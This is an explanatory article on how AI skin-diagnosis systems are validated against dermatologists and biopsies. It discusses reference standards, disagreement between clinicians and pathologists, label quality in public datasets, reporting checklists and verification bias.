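# Clinical validation of AI answers against dermatologists: reference standards, agreement between clinicians, and their limits

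## What it means to check an AI answer against a dermatologist

Clinical validation tests whether a medical tool's answers are good enough to rely on. For an AI system that names skin conditions from photographs, this usually means comparing it with dermatologists, the doctors who specialise in skin, hair and nails. Researchers gather a set of cases, ask dermatologists what each one shows, and count how often the system's answer matches theirs.

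Interest in these systems comes largely from a shortage of specialists. In *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2019) estimated that 1.9 billion people have a skin condition at any one time, and noted that general practitioners and nurses make most of the diagnoses. Earlier research had found that the diagnostic accuracy of such non-specialists ranged from 24% to 70%. Those percentages, like every score for an AI system, depend on someone first deciding what the right answers were.

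### One validation from start to finish

In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, Dolphin and Knowles (2026) tested three general-purpose models that accept a photograph together with a written question. Their cases came from SCIN, a public collection that Google and Stanford researchers assembled by advertising beside Google search results. *Crowdsourcing Dermatology Images with Google Search Ads* (Ward, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes how adults in the United States uploaded one to three pictures of a skin problem. They could then tick boxes for their age and sex, the part of the body, how the skin felt, how long the problem had lasted, and symptoms such as itching or fever. The dermatologists who later labelled each case had only the pictures and these answers, and never met the person.

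Dolphin and Knowles instructed each model to act as a board-certified dermatologist and give a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of up to three possible conditions, each with a confidence rating and a short reason. They ran every case twice, once with the photographs alone and once with the history from the ticked boxes added. The history raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's results on every measure and lowered Gemini 3 Flash Preview's on every measure, so a model's score depends partly on the information it is given.

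The reference answer came from the SCIN dermatologists. Three of them had looked at the same pictures and history for each test case, and each had also listed up to three diagnoses. Dolphin and Knowles combined two of the lists into a reference, giving more weight to diagnoses nearer the top, and scored the third dermatologist in the same way as the models. They repeated this so that each dermatologist was scored in turn, which gave 234 comparisons from 78 cases.

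A model's score also depends on the rule for deciding whether two answers match. The models replied in free text, while SCIN uses 370 fixed categories, so a program had to translate one into the other. Any reply it could not translate counted as wrong. About one in ten of Claude Sonnet 4.6's diagnoses failed at this step when it was given only photographs, mostly because its wording was more specific than the categories. Dolphin and Knowles estimate that this lowered its score by around five percentage points on their strictest measure. SCIN also divides tinea (ringworm, a fungal infection) into separate categories for the body, the groin and the feet. A model that identified the infection but chose the wrong site got no credit, although a clinician would think the answer largely right.

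Other researchers have drawn these lines differently. The three dermatologists who built the list of conditions for Liu and colleagues tried to leave out details that seldom affect what a clinician does next, such as body site. Yet Liu and colleagues counted "contact dermatitis" as wrong when the reference was allergic contact dermatitis. There was a reason to be strict, since the irritant form has a different cause and calls for different treatment, but the resulting score gives no credit for a partly correct answer.

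Finally, the researchers count the matches. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, working from photographs alone, scored 68.4% when any of its suggestions could match any diagnosis either reference dermatologist had listed. With the same cases and answers, it scored 29.1% when its first suggestion had to match the top diagnosis in their combined list. The dermatologist whose diagnoses were left out of the reference scored only 28.6% under that stricter rule, on a set of cases that was harder than SCIN as a whole, so a score of 29.1% does not by itself mean the system is poor.

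Studies often report top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the reference diagnosis is among the system's first k suggestions. Liu and colleagues built an image classifier for 26 common conditions and tested it on 3,756 cases from a teledermatology service, in which dermatologists give advice remotely from photographs and notes. Their 2019 system had a top-1 accuracy of 0.71 and a top-3 accuracy of 0.93. Counting more suggestions can never lower the accuracy. Whether top-3 accuracy is a sensible measure depends on who will read the list, since a clinician may consider all three suggestions and a worried patient may stop at the first.

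### Why skin disease is a hard case

Researchers mark an AI system's answers against a reference standard, which AI researchers usually call the "ground truth". Chen, Mermel and Liu (2021), in *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation*, define it as "the best available method" for establishing whether a patient has the condition in question. They describe a "gold standard" as a reference that the field widely agrees on. Where none exists, they accept a proxy that correlates closely with the patient's outcome. They argue that researchers who have neither should report "agreement" with whatever they used for comparison, rather than "accuracy".

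For a suspected skin cancer, the obvious reference standard is a biopsy, in which a doctor removes a piece of tissue and a pathologist examines it under a microscope. Most skin problems are never biopsied. Liu and colleagues said they used a panel of three dermatologists because confirming every diagnosis by biopsy was impractical, remarking that "rashes are rarely biopsied". In SCIN, which is typical of what people search for on their phones, growths account for less than 5% and rashes, skin infections and contact dermatitis for more than 70%. For many of these conditions, the best available reference is an informed opinion from one clinician, several, or a doctor who followed the patient over time. A biopsy would not always settle the diagnosis either. In *Diagnostic concordance of dermatopathology and PCR in differentiating eczema from psoriasis* (Schmitt, Proksch and colleagues, 2026),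 14 specialists reading the same tissue samples reached only fair agreement.

A dermatologist judging a photograph also has less information than one in a clinic, who can touch the skin, ask another question or order a test. Ward and colleagues report that dermatologists could offer a differential diagnosis for 93% of cases with ten items of history and three readers, compared with 59% of cases with no history and one reader. Because the number of readers also differed, the whole gap cannot be attributed to history, and the amount of history correlated only weakly with the dermatologists' confidence. Ward and colleagues caution that the labels in SCIN "should not be considered equivalent to a clinical diagnosis."

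### A scaly plaque, read ten ways

In an invented case, a patient sends a photograph of a scaly plaque, a raised and rough patch of skin, with a few lines of history. Ten dermatologists look at it independently. Six diagnose psoriasis, a long-term inflammatory disease. Three diagnose eczema, which is also inflammatory but responds to different long-term drugs, and one diagnoses tinea.

The answer distribution of a case is the share of dermatologists who would give each diagnosis as their first choice. In our invented case, the shares are 0.6 for psoriasis, 0.3 for eczema and 0.1 for tinea. We treat these shares as exact, but with real readers, ten answers would give only an estimate of what dermatologists in general would say.

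A study that marks answers by majority vote would record this case as "psoriasis". Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, object that a label backed by six out of ten experts then looks the same as one backed by all ten. They want the people who build test sets to publish the individual answers so that later users can recover the split. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, point out that when only one expert reads each case, nobody can work out from the data how far experts agree, so a lone opinion can't be taken as complete agreement. If a study's only reader were the one dermatologist who said tinea in the plaque case, its right answer would be "tinea", and nothing in the data would show that this opinion was unusual.

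The unusual answer might also be correct. *Clinical Overview of Ringworm*, from the US public health agency CDC, warns clinicians that tinea can be difficult to tell from psoriasis and eczema on examination and recommends a test whenever they suspect it. In the quickest test, which is cheap, a clinician scrapes some scale off the plaque onto a glass slide, adds potassium hydroxide to dissolve the skin material, and looks through a microscope for hyphae, the threads that a fungus grows. If the clinician finds hyphae, the patient has a fungal infection that nine of the ten dermatologists missed. If not, the test doesn't settle whether the patient has psoriasis or eczema.

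The 0.6 is the share of the ten dermatologists who diagnosed psoriasis, not the probability that this patient has it. The two numbers might be close if dermatologists' opinions matched the true diagnoses well across many similar plaques, but checking that would take scrapings or other evidence beyond the ten opinions.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

*Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) divides uncertainty about a reference answer into two parts. Annotation uncertainty comes from the readers, who may be inexperienced, misunderstand the instructions or struggle with the labelling software. Even good dermatologists make occasional mistakes. More readers, better training or a better tool can reduce this uncertainty, usually at considerable cost. Inherent uncertainty comes from the case: the photograph and history do not contain enough information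 to single out one condition, so adding readers does not reduce it.

If a thousand dermatologists read the plaque instead of ten, researchers would know the distribution of answers very precisely, and most of the annotation uncertainty would be gone. But if the shares were still near 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the picture would be just as ambiguous as before. The scraping helps because it adds a fact that none of the readers had. Inherent uncertainty is a limit on what anyone can conclude from this photograph and history, and a different examination of the same patient might remove it within minutes.

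In practice, researchers find it hard to tell careless reading from an ambiguous picture, because both can produce the same disagreement. Agreement doesn't guarantee that a case is easy, either. Stutz and colleagues observe that a few readers may agree by chance on a picture that would have divided a larger group.

Stutz and colleagues illustrate the problem with a real case that six dermatologists read from photographs. Two ranked haemangioma, a benign growth of blood vessels, alone at the top of their lists. A third tied it with melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and a harmless skin tag. The fourth listed only melanoma. The other two ranked other benign growths first, and one of them did not list melanoma. When the researchers modelled which condition the group favoured overall, either haemangioma or melanoma could rank higher, depending on how the uncertainty in the six lists was resolved.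 A conventional test set would record only one diagnosis for this case. But five of the six dermatologists listed melanoma, which may matter more than the top-ranked diagnosis to a doctor deciding whether to take a biopsy.

### Three things a score might measure

A score may be meant to measure how often a system agrees with a clinician, how often it identifies the condition the patient actually has, or how much good its answers do. Writers easily switch between these measures, but they can differ widely, as the plaque shows.

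Suppose six out of ten dermatologists diagnose psoriasis, an AI system gives the same answer, and a skin scraping then shows hyphae, confirming tinea. Any study that uses the majority diagnosis as its reference would mark the system's wrong answer as correct, and would have marked "tinea" as wrong.

A diagnosis that many clinicians would share can still lead to harm. Doctors often treat psoriasis with corticosteroid creams, which calm inflammation, and the CDC warns that these can make ringworm worse. *When Steroids Backfire* (Skalka, Marroquin and colleagues, 2026) describes a 43-year-old man whose primary care provider had diagnosed psoriasis and prescribed a strong steroid cream along with a second anti-inflammatory cream. The rash, a broad scaly plaque on the neck and upper back, faded at first, then returned and spread over three months before dermatologists took a scraping and found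 fungus. The early improvement probably made the original diagnosis look right. The patient did not return after starting antifungal treatment, and a single case can't establish how often such mistakes happen.

A wrong diagnosis can also be harmless. Liu and colleagues note that a clinician who is undecided between eczema and psoriasis may reasonably start a steroid cream without settling the question, because the cream suits both. If tinea is also possible, the sensible next step is instead to take a scraping or, where that is impossible, to try an antifungal cream first, since it could clear tinea and would be unlikely to aggravate eczema. If the plaque were fungal, a system that listed psoriasis, eczema and tinea in that order would be wrong in its first choice but might still help the patient by prompting the test.

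Whether an AI system's list of possible diagnoses helps patients would depend on who read it and what they did about it, and a collection of old photographs doesn't record either. Liu and colleagues' 2019 system matched its reference panel well, but they left that question to future studies in working clinics.

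## Where reference answers come from

The ten dermatologists who looked at the scaly plaque had a photograph and a few lines of history. A doctor who scraped the plaque to test for fungus, or who saw the patient again after a month of treatment, would have had evidence that the ten lacked. Reference answers for skin disease differ mainly in how much the person giving them knew, and this limits what we can learn by comparing an AI system's answers with them.

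If the person who gave the reference answer had more information than the system, the comparison can expose mistakes that anyone might make from the photograph. For example, a skin scraping could show that a plaque had been misdiagnosed from its photograph. But nobody could get some cases right from a photograph, so a system may lose marks for missing something the picture didn't show. Researchers can estimate how often this happens by giving dermatologists the same photographs and scoring their answers against the same reference.

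If the person who supplied the reference answer had only the photograph, the comparison shows whether the system reads photographs as that person does. A mistake they both make counts as a correct answer. The score cannot show that the system is better than that person, because any answer that differs from theirs loses marks.

### Biopsies and laboratory tests

In a biopsy, a pathologist examines cells that a photograph of the skin can't show. Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, used biopsies to label all 656 images in DDI (Diverse Dermatology Images). They searched Stanford's clinic records from 2010 to 2020 for lesions that doctors had photographed and then biopsied. A dermatologist and a pathologist who specialises in skin reviewed the reports and sorted the lesions into benign and malignant.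 This still took some judgement. For example, they labelled one borderline growth malignant because a special stain showed that its cells had lost the protein p16.

Three other dermatologists, who had not seen the pathology results, judged each photograph benign or malignant, and Daneshjou and colleagues took the majority answer. This vote identified 71% of the malignant lesions, so if the study had used it as the reference, about three in ten cancers would have been labeled benign. The vote caught 72% of cancers in patients with the two lightest skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-point scale of how skin reacts to sun, but 59% in those with the two darkest. The result directly measures the errors that can occur when a reference is based only on photographs. Daneshjou and colleagues don't claim that it shows how well dermatologists perform in general, since these three could not examine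 the patients.

Doctors seldom biopsy growths that look harmless, so DDI contains a higher proportion of ambiguous lesions than a clinic would see. This can cause verification bias, a distortion that arises when only some patients, usually the suspicious cases, receive the definitive test. Pathologists also disagree about some lesions. Because a biopsy is a minor operation that can leave a scar, researchers usually rely on tissue that doctors removed for other reasons. Some laboratory tests, such as skin scraping, are cheaper and less invasive, but they can check for fewer conditions.

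### Follow-up and clinic records

Follow-up can also provide evidence that a lesion is benign. *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images* (Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler, 2018) describes 10,015 images of pigmented lesions from a university hospital in Vienna and a skin cancer practice in Queensland, all taken with a dermatoscope, a handheld magnifier with its own light. Pathology confirmed the diagnosis for 53.3% of the images. The researchers instead accepted many of the moles as benign because they had not changed over three visits or 1.5 years.

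Follow-up can establish how a lesion behaved, which is often what a patient most wants to know. But a very slow-growing melanoma might not change visibly in 18 months, and in HAM10000 a single dermatologist decided whether a mole had changed. The method also suits few other conditions, because dermatologists do not usually monitor other harmless growths, and treatment can disguise the course of a rash, as the steroid cream did for the man with the fungal infection. Follow-up is slow, and some patients never return.

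When a lesion had neither a tissue sample nor follow-up, two of the HAM10000 researchers reviewed the image independently and kept it only if both gave the same clear benign diagnosis. A few facial growths had a fourth kind of evidence, from a microscope that images living skin in nearly cellular detail. The mix of evidence varied greatly with the source of the images, as these figures from Tschandl and colleagues show.

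| Source of images | Images | Confirmed by pathology | Melanomas | Moles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queensland practice | 2,259 | 100% | 342 | 803 |
| Vienna, scanned slides | 439 | 100% | 67 | 350 |
| Vienna, current database | 3,363 | 77.1% | 680 | 1,832 |
| Vienna, mole monitoring | 3,954 | 1.2% | 24 | 3,720 |

More than half of the moles in HAM10000 came from the monitoring programme, where pathologists had confirmed almost none of the diagnoses. Daneshjou and colleagues note that pathology confirmed every malignant lesion in the dataset, so the label "melanoma" rests on stronger evidence than the label "mole". If an unbiopsied "mole" were actually a melanoma, a system that identified it correctly would be scored as giving a false positive. Tschandl and colleagues also excluded lesions whose pathology report was undecided, such as one that favoured a mole but could not rule out an early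 melanoma. Excluding these lesions makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it also makes the test easier than clinical practice.

A treating dermatologist's record can also capture what a photograph leaves out. The diagnosis already exists, so researchers pay mainly for access and data cleaning. Cleaning can take substantial work: even in the pathology records for HAM10000, Tschandl and colleagues found typing errors, inconsistent terms and several diagnoses for one lesion. A clinic record is also usually one person's opinion. The doctor may have recorded a working diagnosis to start treatment and had no reason to correct it later.

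The type of doctor who wrote the record also matters. *Deep learning models across the range of skin disease*, a commentary on a review of the field, points out that some studies take their reference diagnoses from primary care physicians. It argues for using dermatologists' diagnoses instead because they are more accurate. That is reasonable when both doctors have examined the patient, but a dermatologist with only one blurred photograph may know less than a primary care physician who saw the rash and how it responded to treatment.

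### Dermatologists reading the photograph

Most cases in the SCIN collection have a single-clinician reference, meaning one clinician's answer. Ward and colleagues used ten US dermatologists, who averaged about 15 years' experience. Three of them read each of the first 750 submissions that came with self-reported information, and one read each of the others, which make up about 85% of the 5,033 cases. None of the labels is based on a biopsy, and nobody followed up with the contributors, although 54% of the submissions concerned a problem less than a week old that might have looked different a few days later.

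Ward and colleagues argue that photographs are suitable for labelling many common conditions, though not cancers, which need a biopsy. Labelling from photographs is also the cheapest way to get new labels from a specialist. But a single reading shows only what one dermatologist thought, and the format of SCIN's published labels can obscure this.

As Dolphin and Knowles explain, the top diagnosis on each SCIN dermatologist's list receives a weight of 1, the next 1/2 and the last 1/3. The dataset's makers add up the weights from all the readers of a case and scale them to sum to one. If only one dermatologist looked at our plaque and listed psoriasis, eczema and tinea in that order, the weights would total about 1.83, and dividing each by that total would give 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18. These numbers are close to the 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 that we obtained from ten dermatologists, but they come from one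 person's ranking and a fixed formula, so they would be the same whether or not the other nine agreed.

A panel reference combines the independent answers of several clinicians. It can show what dermatologists tend to say about a picture, and it reduces the effect of one unusual opinion, although the result depends on the voting rule. Each extra reader adds to the cost but does not remove inherent uncertainty. This is why a majority vote among DDI's three dermatologists could correct one reader's mistake and still miss many cancers.

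Some researchers add adjudication, in which the readers discuss their disagreements or a further reader settles them. In radiology, *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (Duggan, Reicher and Shetty, 2021) compared individual readings, majority votes and panel discussion to find which gave the most agreement and the most reproducible labels. Six radiologists examined 1,100 chest X-rays for six findings, including fractures and enlarged hearts. Discussion can bring out a detail that only one reader noticed, but it can also let a confident colleague sway the rest, and it takes up several specialists' time at once. Reproducible labels are valuable, but they can still be wrong if the panel makes the same mistake each time.

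### Labels copied from atlases and websites

In *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks Trained on Clinical Images in Dermatology*, Groh, Harris and colleagues (2021) built Fitzpatrick17k from 16,577 pictures of 114 conditions in two online atlases, DermaAmin and Atlas Dermatologico, and kept the atlases' diagnoses. They did not know whether a biopsy had confirmed any of these diagnoses, so the dataset's biopsy-proven share is unknown. Whoever first labelled a picture may have examined the patient and read a pathology report, or may have guessed, and the label does not show which.

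Copying labels takes little effort, which is how the dataset could be so large. The researchers put most of their effort into skin type, for which human annotators supplied 72,277 ratings. To check the diagnoses, they had a dermatologist review a random sample of 504 images, about 3% of the total. The dermatologist considered 69.0% of them diagnostic of the labelled condition and 3.4% wrongly labelled. Another 19.2% might have been diagnostic but would have needed further tests, 6.3% only resembled the condition, and the rest were classed as "other". A second dermatologist confirmed the error rate.

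If the sample was typical, about 560 labels in the full dataset (3.4%) would be wrong. But both dermatologists were looking at photographs, so they could catch a wrong label only if it did not fit the picture. If a patient had tinea that looked exactly like psoriasis and the image was labelled "psoriasis", they would have missed the error.

Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh (2024), in *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets*, found errors by looking for duplicate images. They used software to compare every image in Fitzpatrick17k with every other, then inspected the 1,425 most similar pairs by eye. More than 98% were duplicates. In 93 of these pairs, the two images had different diagnoses. Unless the two categories overlap, at least one of the labels must be wrong, and no dermatologist is needed to find the error. The audit also found photographs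 of plants and animals, X-rays and microscope slides, none of which the dataset marks as unsuitable.

Researchers have begun to use the corrected version. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026) followed the audit's list and kept 11,394 of the 16,577 images, discarding nearly a third. Cleaning can change scores substantially, in either direction. Groh and colleagues' 2021 image classifier named the right condition in 26.7% of the images that a dermatologist had verified and 20.2% of a random selection. After Abhishek and colleagues removed duplicates and retrained the classifier, its accuracy was 4.65% on the verified images and 24.05% on the random selection. They warn against comparing these results directly with the originals, because they also split the images differently between training and testing.

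The same audit found 18 pairs of images in HAM10000 that the records listed as different lesions but that showed the same one. It checked for duplicate images but did not check the diagnoses, so it provides little evidence about how reliable the diagnoses of the unbiopsied moles are.

### Replies written by an expert

When a system answers patients' questions in full sentences, researchers may ask a clinician to write a reply and use that as the reference. The clinician normally sees only what the patient sent. Writing a reply takes longer than choosing a diagnosis from a list, so researchers may be tempted to collect only one for each question.

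One dermatologist might tell a patient with a plaque that it is probably psoriasis and describe the treatment. Another might decline to name a condition and recommend a skin scraping. Both replies could be sensible, but if the first were the reference answer, a system that gave the second would match it poorly. A written reply shows what one clinician thought worth saying at the time, but not that anything left out was wrong or unimportant. Some researchers therefore mark answers against a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet.

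### When a score deserves the word "accuracy"

Chen, Mermel and Liu argue in *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation* that the terms "accuracy", "sensitivity" and "specificity" require a gold standard or a close proxy for the patient's outcome. DDI meets this condition for telling benign lesions from malignant ones, since doctors generally accept pathology as the test for skin cancer. SCIN has no record of what happened to its contributors, so nobody can use it to check whether the labels track outcomes, and on this argument a score on SCIN measures agreement with the labels.

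Papers often use looser terms. *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), for example, describes testing Google's Gemini models on SCIN by their top-1, top-3 and top-10 accuracy against the "ground truth skin conditions". Calling these "reference answers" would not change the results, but it would make clear that the model is not necessarily wrong when it disagrees with the label.

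Chen, Mermel and Liu accept that a reference standard is established by "opinion and practice" among doctors, laboratories and regulators. If dermatologists were content to diagnose common rashes from photographs, their readings could arguably serve as a reference standard for those rashes. But the profession's acceptance doesn't show that the readings are linked to outcomes, and the DDI result is a reason to want evidence of that link before relying on this argument for anything that might be cancer.

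### What researchers have to disclose

Readers can judge a reference answer only if the researchers describe it. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) adds or modifies 18 items in a 2015 checklist for studies of diagnostic tests. More than 240 people took part in developing it.

Under the STARD-AI checklist, researchers should say who labelled the data, how experienced they were, and whether they did it as part of the patient's care or afterwards. Researchers should describe the reference standard in enough detail for others to repeat it, and justify the choice if there were alternatives. They should also report how they dealt with unclear or missing reference results.

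Under a further item, researchers should disclose whether the people who assessed the reference had clinical information or knew the AI system's result, because a dermatologist who has seen that result may be influenced by it. Under another, they should report the time between the system's test and the reference, and any treatment in between, because a rash can change with time or treatment.

These items require only disclosure, so a study could satisfy them by stating that one dermatologist looked at each photograph once. None explicitly requires a study to report how often the readers agreed, or to include the individual answers that Lionetti and colleagues want test-set builders to publish.

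Dermatology has its own checklist, CLEAR Derm. The 19 members of an AI working group at the International Skin Imaging Collaboration, which runs a large public archive of skin images, agreed on it in two rounds of discussion and published it as *Checklist for Evaluation of Image-Based Artificial Intelligence Reports in Dermatology* (2022). It covers more than reference answers. *Use of AI in Identification of Sexually Transmitted Infections and Anogenital Dermatoses*, a review that scored studies against the checklist, used 25 items on data, technique, technical assessment and application.

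*Development and validation of an artificial intelligence-powered acne grading system* followed both the CLEAR Derm and STARD guidelines, and it gives enough detail for readers to trace how its labels were made. The researchers used clinic records to find patients with acne. Seven dermatologists then graded photographs of 40 patients, and the three with the highest agreement scores graded the remaining 1,461 records. The median of their three grades became the "true label". Doctors who had met the patients therefore established who had acne, while the severity grades came from photographs. Choosing graders for their agreement makes the labels more consistent but doesn't show that they are more correct.

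Reviews suggest that practice is uneven. *Systematic review of deep learning image analyses* assessed studies of skin disease with a quality tool in line with CLEAR Derm, and rated 59 of them, or 92%, at high risk of bias. That rating covers a study's whole design, so it does not show how many had a poor reference standard. Escalé-Besa, Vidal-Alaball and colleagues (2024), in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence for Skin Disease Diagnosis in Primary Care*, counted the types of reference standard used in 15 studies published between 2019 and 2022. Six relied on agreement among dermatologists alone and two on biopsies alone. Another six combined dermatologists' opinions or monitoring with biopsies or clinic visits, and one did not describe its reference. Fourteen studies therefore named their type of reference, but STARD-AI now calls for far more detail than that, and the count does not show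 how many of the fourteen would meet the newer standard.

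## Biopsy as the reference, and how far pathologists agree

Researchers who build test sets often use the diagnosis in a biopsy report as the right answer, but a pathologist made that diagnosis by eye. The pathologist examines thin, stained slices of the removed tissue and judges features such as the lesion's size, its symmetry and how abnormal the cell nuclei look. In growths of pigment cells, which include moles and melanomas, these features vary along continuous scales "with no objective break points" (Piepkorn, Longton and colleagues, 2019, *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions*), so each pathologist has to decide how much abnormality makes a melanoma.

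### Eight pathologists and 792 lesions

*Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma* (Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues, 2025) measured how far pathologists agree about lesions that doctors had removed on suspicion of melanoma. Eight German university hospitals supplied 792 consecutive lesions. Eight pathologists from outside those hospitals, with a median of 34 years' experience, each examined a scanned slide of every lesion, with details such as the patient's age, history of melanoma and the site on the body. They classified each lesion as invasive melanoma (which has grown into the deeper skin), non-invasive melanoma (which is confined to the top layer), a mole, or any other diagnosis.

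All eight pathologists gave the same answer for 424 of the 792 lesions (53.5%), and at least five agreed on 720 (90.9%). For the other 72, the most experienced pathologist's answer became the reference. This pathologist diagnosed invasive melanoma more often than any of the others, and gave that diagnosis for 37 of the 72. A different tie-breaker might well have produced different reference diagnoses.

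Disagreement was greatest for early melanomas. All eight pathologists agreed on only 10 of the 73 non-invasive melanomas, compared with 238 of the 373 moles. Among invasive melanomas, they were unanimous on 30 of the 37 that were more than 4 mm thick but on only 23 of the 103 that measured 1 mm or less. They reached no majority on 34 of those thin melanomas. Screening mostly finds thin and non-invasive melanomas, so the reference is weakest for the cancers that an early-detection tool is meant to catch.

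The panel's diagnosis differed from that of the hospital's own pathologist in 118 cases (14.9%). The hospitals had called 53 of these lesions invasive melanoma, and the panel reclassified 27 as non-invasive melanoma, 15 as moles and 11 as something else. The panel also diagnosed melanoma in 15 lesions that the hospitals had called moles.

The hospital may sometimes have been right when the panel disagreed with it, because a hospital pathologist can order special stains that mark particular proteins in the cells, and the panel did not have these. The 14.9% is therefore not a reliable error rate for routine pathology. A hospital mistake seems likelier in the 11 cases where all eight panel members independently agreed on a different diagnosis.

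### Reading the same slide twice

Joann Elmore once had a skin biopsy that received three independent interpretations, ranging from benign to invasive melanoma. That experience prompted a larger study. For *Pathologists’ diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations* (2017), Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues recruited 187 pathologists from ten US states and gave each 48 biopsies from a pool of 240, with one glass slide per biopsy. The researchers grouped the diagnoses into five classes by how serious the lesion was and how doctors would treat it.

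At least eight months later, 118 of the pathologists read slides from the same set again, without being told they had seen them before. The table shows how often a pathologist's two readings fell into the same class, how often two different pathologists agreed, and how often a pathologist matched a panel of three experienced dermatopathologists (pathologists who specialise in skin).

| Class and example | Same pathologist, second reading | Two different pathologists | Match with expert panel |
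|---|---|---|---|
| I: ordinary mole | 77% | 71% | 92% |
| II: moderately abnormal mole | 35% | 25% | 25% |
| III: non-invasive melanoma | 60% | 45% | 40% |
| IV: thin invasive melanoma | 63% | 46% | 43% |
| V: thicker invasive melanoma | 83% | 77% | 72% |
| All | 67% | 55% | 52% |

The first two columns of percentages group the slides by the class a pathologist first chose, and the last groups them by the panel's class. Overall, when pathologists read a slide again, they chose a different class about a third of the time. Differences in training between pathologists cannot explain that. If a study had used one of these pathologists as its reference, some of its reference diagnoses would have depended on when the pathologist read the slides.

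Everyday practice is easier than this test. Elmore and colleagues deliberately chose many difficult biopsies. Only 10% were class I, compared with 83% in a large US health plan. The pathologists also couldn't ask a colleague or order further tests. After adjusting for the usual mix of cases, Elmore and colleagues estimated that an expert panel would confirm 82.8% of diagnoses and judge 8.0% too severe and 9.2% too mild. But it would confirm only 35% of class III and 51% of class IV diagnoses.

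Some of the disagreement was only about wording. The pathologists used an average of ten different terms for each biopsy, but many of them would have led to the same treatment. The scheme removes these differences by grouping terms by treatment, and a 2023 revision reduced its five classes to four. According to *Pre and post-analytical guidelines for the microscopic diagnosis of melanoma*, from the Brazilian Society of Pathology, few pathologists use it.

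### Carcinomas that look like warts

Pathologists also disagree about growths that do not come from pigment cells. Squamous cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, can look like a wart under the microscope, especially in a small or shallow sample. Petzold, Wessely and colleagues (2025), in *An artificial intelligence model of whole-slide pathology specimens*, asked six dermatopathologists to choose between the two for 73 slides. All six agreed on 43 slides (58.9%) and split evenly on five.

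Part of this disagreement may be due to missing information. The six did not know the patient's age or sex or where the growth was, whereas the pathologists who made the original diagnoses did. In the full collection, the carcinoma patients averaged about 79 years old and the wart patients about 64.

Petzold and colleagues had trained an AI model to make the same choice. Compared with the original diagnoses, their 2025 model correctly identified 82.4% of carcinomas and 97.4% of warts. Compared with the majority diagnosis of the six dermatopathologists, excluding the five ties, it correctly identified 85.2% and 95.1%. The percentages changed little, but changing the reference could change whether the model's answer on a single slide counted as correct. For example, the model classified one growth as a wart with 99.7% confidence, and all six dermatopathologists also called it a wart, but the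 model's answer was counted as wrong because the original diagnosis was carcinoma.

The model agreed with the six pathologists on every slide where they were unanimous. In four cases, most of the pathologists favoured a wart although the original diagnosis was carcinoma. Petzold and colleagues suggest that pathologists may lean towards carcinoma when in doubt, for fear of missing a cancer. If so, collecting more routine reports would not remove the error, because the reports would share the same bias.

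### Why biopsy is still worth having

A pathologist can measure how deep a tumour has grown, which nobody can do from a photograph. In the German study, the panel disagreed with the dermatologist's pre-biopsy diagnosis in 264 (33.5%) of the cases with a recorded confidence rating, more than twice the rate at which it disagreed with the hospital pathologists. In 168 of these cases, the dermatologist had suspected melanoma and the panel ruled it out. In another 35, the panel found melanoma where the dermatologist had put a different diagnosis first.

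Not all of the 168 cases were blunders, since a dermatologist who thinks a lesion might be melanoma has good reason to remove it and check. The dermatologists also had some sense of when they might be wrong. The panel disagreed with 18.4% of the diagnoses the dermatologists were most confident about and 71.4% of those they were least confident about, although the latter group included only 14 diagnoses.

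Agreement between pathologists is also high for many diagnoses. *Digital Pathology*, a review, describes a study that supported US approval of slide scanners. When pathologists in that study reread glass slides after at least four weeks, the second diagnosis differed from the first in only 4.6% of cases. *MGH Whole Slide Imaging Teleconsultation Practice in Dermatopathology* (Jones, Nazarian and colleagues, 2014) compared readings of 52 skin cases on glass and on screen. The readings differed in a major way in only two cases, even though a community hospital had sent all 52 for expert advice. Biopsy is a strong reference for telling a thick melanoma from an ordinary mole, but it is much weaker for the lesions in between.

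Researchers must therefore decide what to do when a pathologist's report does not give a definite diagnosis. The HAM10000 dataset excludes such lesions. In *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence for melanoma diagnosis (PROVE-AI study)*, two dermatologists read each borderline report and classed the lesion as "melanoma" or "not melanoma", and a third settled any disagreement. The reference for those lesions was therefore based on dermatologists' interpretation of the pathologist's report.

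### Lesions that nobody biopsied

Even a pathologist who never made a mistake could only diagnose tissue that a doctor had removed. Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 pigmented lesions, of which 50 are melanomas. Its doctors biopsy the 200 that look most suspicious, while an AI system assesses photographs of all 1,000 and flags possible melanomas.

| | Biopsied | Not biopsied | All lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
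| Melanomas | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Melanomas flagged | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Benign lesions | 160 | 790 | 950 |
| Benign lesions flagged | 80 | 110 | 190 |
| Sensitivity (share of melanomas flagged) | 90% | 40% | 80% |
| Specificity (share of benign lesions not flagged) | 50% | 86% | 80% |

Because of verification bias, researchers who studied only the biopsied lesions would report a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 50%, when both are really 80%. Their study would overstate sensitivity because it leaves out the melanomas that doctors overlooked, which were also hard for the system. It would understate specificity because it leaves out the easy benign lesions. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the same two distortions when only patients with a positive result receive the definitive test.

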